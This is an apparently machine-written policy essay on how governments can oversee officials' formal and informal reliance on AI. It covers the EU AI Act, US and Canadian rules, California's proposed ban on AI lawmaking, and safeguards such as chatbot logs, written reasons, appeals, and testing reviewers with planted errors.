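Article 14 names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system, and requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, since the professionals in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment followed a discriminatory system despite a warning. A separate article requires agencies to give overseers training and authority. None of the three rules sets a minimum time per file. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) had already quoted a warning that people may "rubber stamp" prepared decisions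 because they lack time, context or skills.

The European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the postponement became law in July. An agency that introduces a benefits system today can run it for a year before Article 14 applies, though the GDPR already does. Even then, the Act will exempt many systems that only prepare a case for a human to assess, which gives suppliers a reason to describe a tool that recommends refusals as one that summarises files. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, so a personal risk score should still count as high-risk.

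Under the Act, a general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk merely because a caseworker could misuse it. If an agency adapts one to decide benefit claims, the agency takes on the duties of a supplier. But if a caseworker privately uses one to decide claims, the agency has no system to assess or appoint an overseer for. The Act's high-risk list also leaves out drafting laws.

An agency can argue that a system falls below the American threshold by saying that its answer was only one factor among several. Justin Fox, who used ChatGPT to pick humanities grants to cancel, called its answers an "intermediary step", and that kind of description could keep a tool below the threshold. The memorandum also directs agencies to "accelerate" their use of AI, as Caputo notes. It doesn't bind Congress, and the White House can change it without a vote.

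Canada's directive has the broadest scope on paper because it covers systems that only support a decision, which could include a caseworker's chatbot. But it relies on the department to assess each system before using it, and caseworkers' private chats don't go through that assessment. Even for official systems, the department itself answers the questionnaire that sets the impact level. An answer that slightly understates the impact could put a system at a level where no human has to make the final decision.

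Australia still has no general law on automated decisions, although the Robodebt inquiry recommended one in 2023. On 7 September 2026, an independent member of parliament introduced a bill for one, described in Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The bill would require agencies to tell people about automation and would give staff the power to override it, according to an article republished by Kate Chaney MP (2026). The government is unlikely to support the bill because the Attorney-General is developing a separate framework.

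Even a perfectly enforced oversight rule can make an agency's decisions worse, because human reviewers can add more errors than they remove. Review also takes staff time, whether or not the reviewer catches anything.

Oversight of AI agents also raises the question of who is responsible for each agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each agent to an identified legal person, with a means of revoking the agent's authority. Government computers could then block unregistered agents. This might stop a caseworker from connecting an unapproved agent to the benefits database, but not from reading a chatbot's answer on a phone and typing it in. The paper lists real-world testing of the scheme as an open question.

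### California's proposed limit on AI lawmaking

None of the rules above covers lawmakers. Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, plans to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in the making of laws. Krell told NPR that lawmakers could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws.

The amendment would go into Article IV of the state constitution, which covers the legislature. It needs approval from two-thirds of each house (54 of 80 Assembly members and 27 of 40 senators) and then from voters. Krell chose this route over an ordinary bill partly because it would make the public discuss what role AI should have.

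A law would be invalid if AI had replaced human decision-making in creating it. Krell did not explain who would determine this or how. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, objected that a ban on using AI must be precise about what it forbids and to whom. Without that precision, a lawmaker can't tell when help from AI would count as replacing human decision-making.

### Why it is hard to prove that AI replaced human judgement

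In one sense, AI can't replace California's legislators, because only they can vote. Albania's Constitutional Court similarly held that using AI doesn't change who exercises public power. But if human votes are enough to satisfy the amendment, it would prohibit nothing that legislators could actually do. To have any effect, it must apply to what happens before the vote.

Counting the words that AI wrote in a law would not show who chose the policy. In Porto Alegre, ChatGPT wrote an entire ordinance, but the councilman who asked for it had already chosen the policy. In Kingsland, ChatGPT suggested a water fee that nobody had asked for. If an official had retyped the fee provision by hand, the count of AI-written words in it would have been zero.

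A better test is whether the lawmaker would have made the same choice without AI. But few lawmakers record their views before using a chatbot, so a court would have to rely mostly on their later recollections. A legislator whose law is at risk has a reason to remember forming those views before consulting the AI.

It is also unclear whose judgement counts. Suppose a sponsor copies a bill from a chatbot without reading it, and a committee then spends three weeks improving it. Human judgement has shaped the law, though not the sponsor's. If instead the other members also approve the bill without reading it, this is hard to distinguish from passing a lobbyist's draft unread, which doesn't invalidate a law.

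Evidence would also be hard to get. Some local governments have already withheld chat logs as legally privileged, and courts are generally reluctant to examine how a legislature reached a properly recorded vote. Yet any business that disliked a new rule could allege that AI had replaced human judgement and ask a court to order the release of staff chat logs.

The amendment's penalty is so severe that it could make AI use even harder to detect. Several lawmakers have voluntarily disclosed that AI helped write their bills. They would stop disclosing this if it could get a law struck down.

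California's new employment law suggests a more precise rule. The No Robo Bosses Act, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from using AI as the sole basis for firing or disciplining someone. If AI was the primary evaluator, a person must review and corroborate the result, according to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). A legislature could similarly require its members to check independently any fee, penalty or definition that an AI system proposed. Such a rule would still be difficult to enforce, but members would know what they had to do.

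An earlier bill by Krell, AB 316, avoids the problem of measuring AI's influence. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the bill became law in 2025 and bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This could apply to informal reliance as much as to an approved system, because the rule is the same however much the defendant relied on the AI. But the law removes only that defense, so the injured person still needs a valid claim, and officials often have legal protection from being sued personally.

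### Limits borrowed from administrative law

American law has long limited how Congress delegates decisions to agencies, whose experts know far more than its members do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests applying the same limits to AI. Caputo mainly discusses tasks in AI regulation, such as setting risk thresholds, and calls the analysis preliminary, but the limits could also apply to a benefits system.

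Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide any decision it delegates. An AI system told to "allocate housing money fairly" would have to work out what fairness means, while one told to rank tenants by the share of income they spend on rent would have much less to decide. Congress must also be explicit when it delegates questions of major importance. By analogy, a legislature could reserve some choices for people, such as how generous benefits should be.

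These limits may be weaker than they sound. The only year in which the Supreme Court struck down federal statutes for lacking an intelligible principle was 1935, and Caputo notes that the Court recently declined to revive the doctrine. A vague instruction is also riskier when given to a chatbot than to an agency, because a court can question the agency's staff about how they understood their task.

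Agencies must also give the true reasons for their decisions, and courts can set aside a decision if the agency ignored important evidence. A chatbot's explanation might satisfy a court without being the true reason, so this requirement works better if it applies to the official. Public comment on proposed rules is another safeguard, and it might have caught Kingsland's mistaken annual fee.

Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier" for systems that agencies already use, which would record each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and version. Courts would give more weight to an agency's decisions if it had audited its AI against set standards. Caputo admits that accumulated procedures have slowed American government, but expects one audit to cover many decisions. An agency could still defeat the purpose of the audit by testing only easy cases or choosing a lenient auditor.

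An agency can't prepare a dossier on a chatbot it doesn't know its staff are using, but the requirement could still help afterward. The government's first account of how it cancelled the humanities grants left out ChatGPT. If the law had required a dossier, that omission would itself have been a breach, and the grantees would not have had to show first that the record was incomplete.

### Disclosing AI drafts

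A rule that officials must disclose AI drafting requires few resources and directly addresses informal reliance on AI. But it is easy to break because AI text carries no reliable mark, and congressional staff already treat chatbot use as something to hide. Enforcement would depend on leaks, logs and slips such as the "Claude responded:" label in a defence bill amendment.

A rule that made officials label every document AI has touched would fail in another way. Most documents would soon carry the label, and a council couldn't tell whether AI had corrected a comma or invented a fee. A list of the choices the AI supplied would be more useful. An official could have told Kingsland's council in a note that ChatGPT had proposed a $25 annual registration fee, and any member could then have asked the water department whether that was right. Writing such a list might take ten minutes, and the official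 would have to look for those choices.

Australia is introducing a more general duty. From 10 December 2026, organisations' privacy policies must describe the kinds of decisions that computer programs make and the personal information those programs use, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). The duty covers federal agencies as well as companies, but only for programs that the organisation itself has arranged to use, which would normally exclude a caseworker's private chatbot. The policies also tell people little about their own case, since a tenant who reads one learns only that software plays a part in some decisions.

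### Keeping chatbot logs

Records of what officials asked a chatbot are the best evidence of informal reliance, as both Kingsland and the humanities grants showed. Governments are still deciding which logs to keep. The state of Georgia's AI council discussed how long to retain them in January 2026, and a presentation by the council (Georgia AI Advisory Council, 2026) lists some approaches used elsewhere. These include treating chats as "transitory by default" and having staff declare which ones are records. Agencies can usually delete transitory records once they have served their immediate purpose. Either approach would let the most revealing chats be lost, because an official who copied a decision from a chatbot is unlikely to volunteer the evidence.

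Storing the logs would cost almost nothing. Georgia's pilot of ChatGPT had produced more than 6,500 messages by then. At five kilobytes each, they would take up about 33 megabytes, less than a few minutes of video. The main expense is searching the logs and removing confidential information before release. Officials may also ask fewer honest questions if they expect a reporter to read them, and a minister afraid to ask a chatbot for objections may make worse decisions.

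The best compromise would be to save everything automatically in accounts the agency controls and limit who can see it. A chat about a tenant's claim could go into the claim file and stay there until the deadline for appeals has passed. Chats about policy could stay closed for some years unless a court or an auditor needed them.

Officials could evade these rules by using a chatbot on a personal phone. Banning personal accounts would help only if the approved chatbot were good enough that staff had little reason to use another. Congressional press aides, for example, have a reason to use another if their official version of Copilot won't write criticism of the other party. Logs will therefore catch careless and honest officials more often than those determined to evade them, but many officials who rely on chatbots may be careless.

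### Reasons in the official's own words

Agencies could require officials to write the reasons for a decision themselves. The rule would apply to all decisions, so nobody would have to prove that AI was involved. An official who can't explain why a lodger counts as part of the household may also notice the problem before the decision letter goes out.

Explaining refusals takes a manageable amount of staff time. If an agency refuses 20,000 claims a year and each explanation takes five minutes, it needs about 1,670 hours, or roughly one full-time caseworker. Requiring an explanation for every approval would take far more work and benefit few people.

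An official who must give reasons for a decision can evade the requirement by asking a chatbot for them and changing a few words. A rule can make this less rewarding by also requiring the official to cite the documents that settled the case and answer the applicant's main argument. A chatbot can do that too if it has the whole file, so the appeals body should sometimes question the official in person. Fox could not say how ChatGPT had understood "DEI", and that came out only because he had to testify.

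Reasons are also better evidence of independent thought if caseworkers write them before seeing the system's proposal. An agency can enforce that order in its own software, but it can't stop a caseworker from consulting a chatbot first.

### Appeals to a person with time and power

The GDPR, the British Act and the American memorandum all call for some form of human review on request. Appeals are one of the few safeguards that work equally well for formal delegation and informal reliance, provided the appeals officer examines the case afresh. A tenant who proves that the lodger pays rent separately should win the appeal whether the error came from a caseworker, an approved system or ChatGPT.

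The weakness of appeals is that many people never file one. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses a benefit to 50 tenants. If ten appeal and eight win, the other 42 still lose money they were entitled to. People who are ill, poor or unfamiliar with the language may be the least likely to appeal, and they often need the benefit most.

A successful appeal may help only the person who brought it, as tribunal rulings against individual Robodebt debts showed. After losing an appeal, an agency should have to look for similar cases, and it should publish how often it loses and why. It should also suspend debt collection while an appeal is pending, so that people don't lose their homes over debts that are later overturned.

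An appeals officer may repeat the caseworker's mistake if they consult the same chatbot or have 60 cases to finish in a day. Appeals also do little about bad laws, because a resident who thinks a fee is too high usually has to persuade the council or wait for an election. A court can strike down a law that breaks the constitution or was passed without a required hearing, but not one that is merely careless.

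### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Green's proposal to make agencies prove that oversight works could become a continuing duty. An agency would regularly add files with known errors to its reviewers' queue and publish how many they caught. Airports already test screeners in a similar way by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. None of the oversight rules in the EU, the United States or Canada specifically requires such a test.

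An office can learn little about one person from a small test. A caseworker who catches 30 percent of errors in the long run could easily catch from two to ten of 20 planted ones, or 10 to 50 percent. With 200 planted errors spread across an office that catches 30 percent, the result would usually fall between 24 and 36 percent. At six minutes a file, those 200 checks would take 20 hours. The test also needs files with correct results, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

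Agencies could cheat by planting only obvious mistakes, and staff may learn to recognise the test files. An outside auditor could reduce both problems by choosing errors that had previously passed review and led to successful appeals. The agency must also make sure no test file leads to a real letter or payment.

An agency can't plant errors in an official's private chat with a chatbot. For informal reliance, the closest equivalent is to pick finished decisions at random and have a second person decide them again from the original documents, without seeing the first answer. This finds bad decisions whatever caused them. It doubles the work on those cases, so an agency could do it only for a sample. It wouldn't show that a chatbot caused a bad decision, but it would give the agency a reason to ask the official how they made it.
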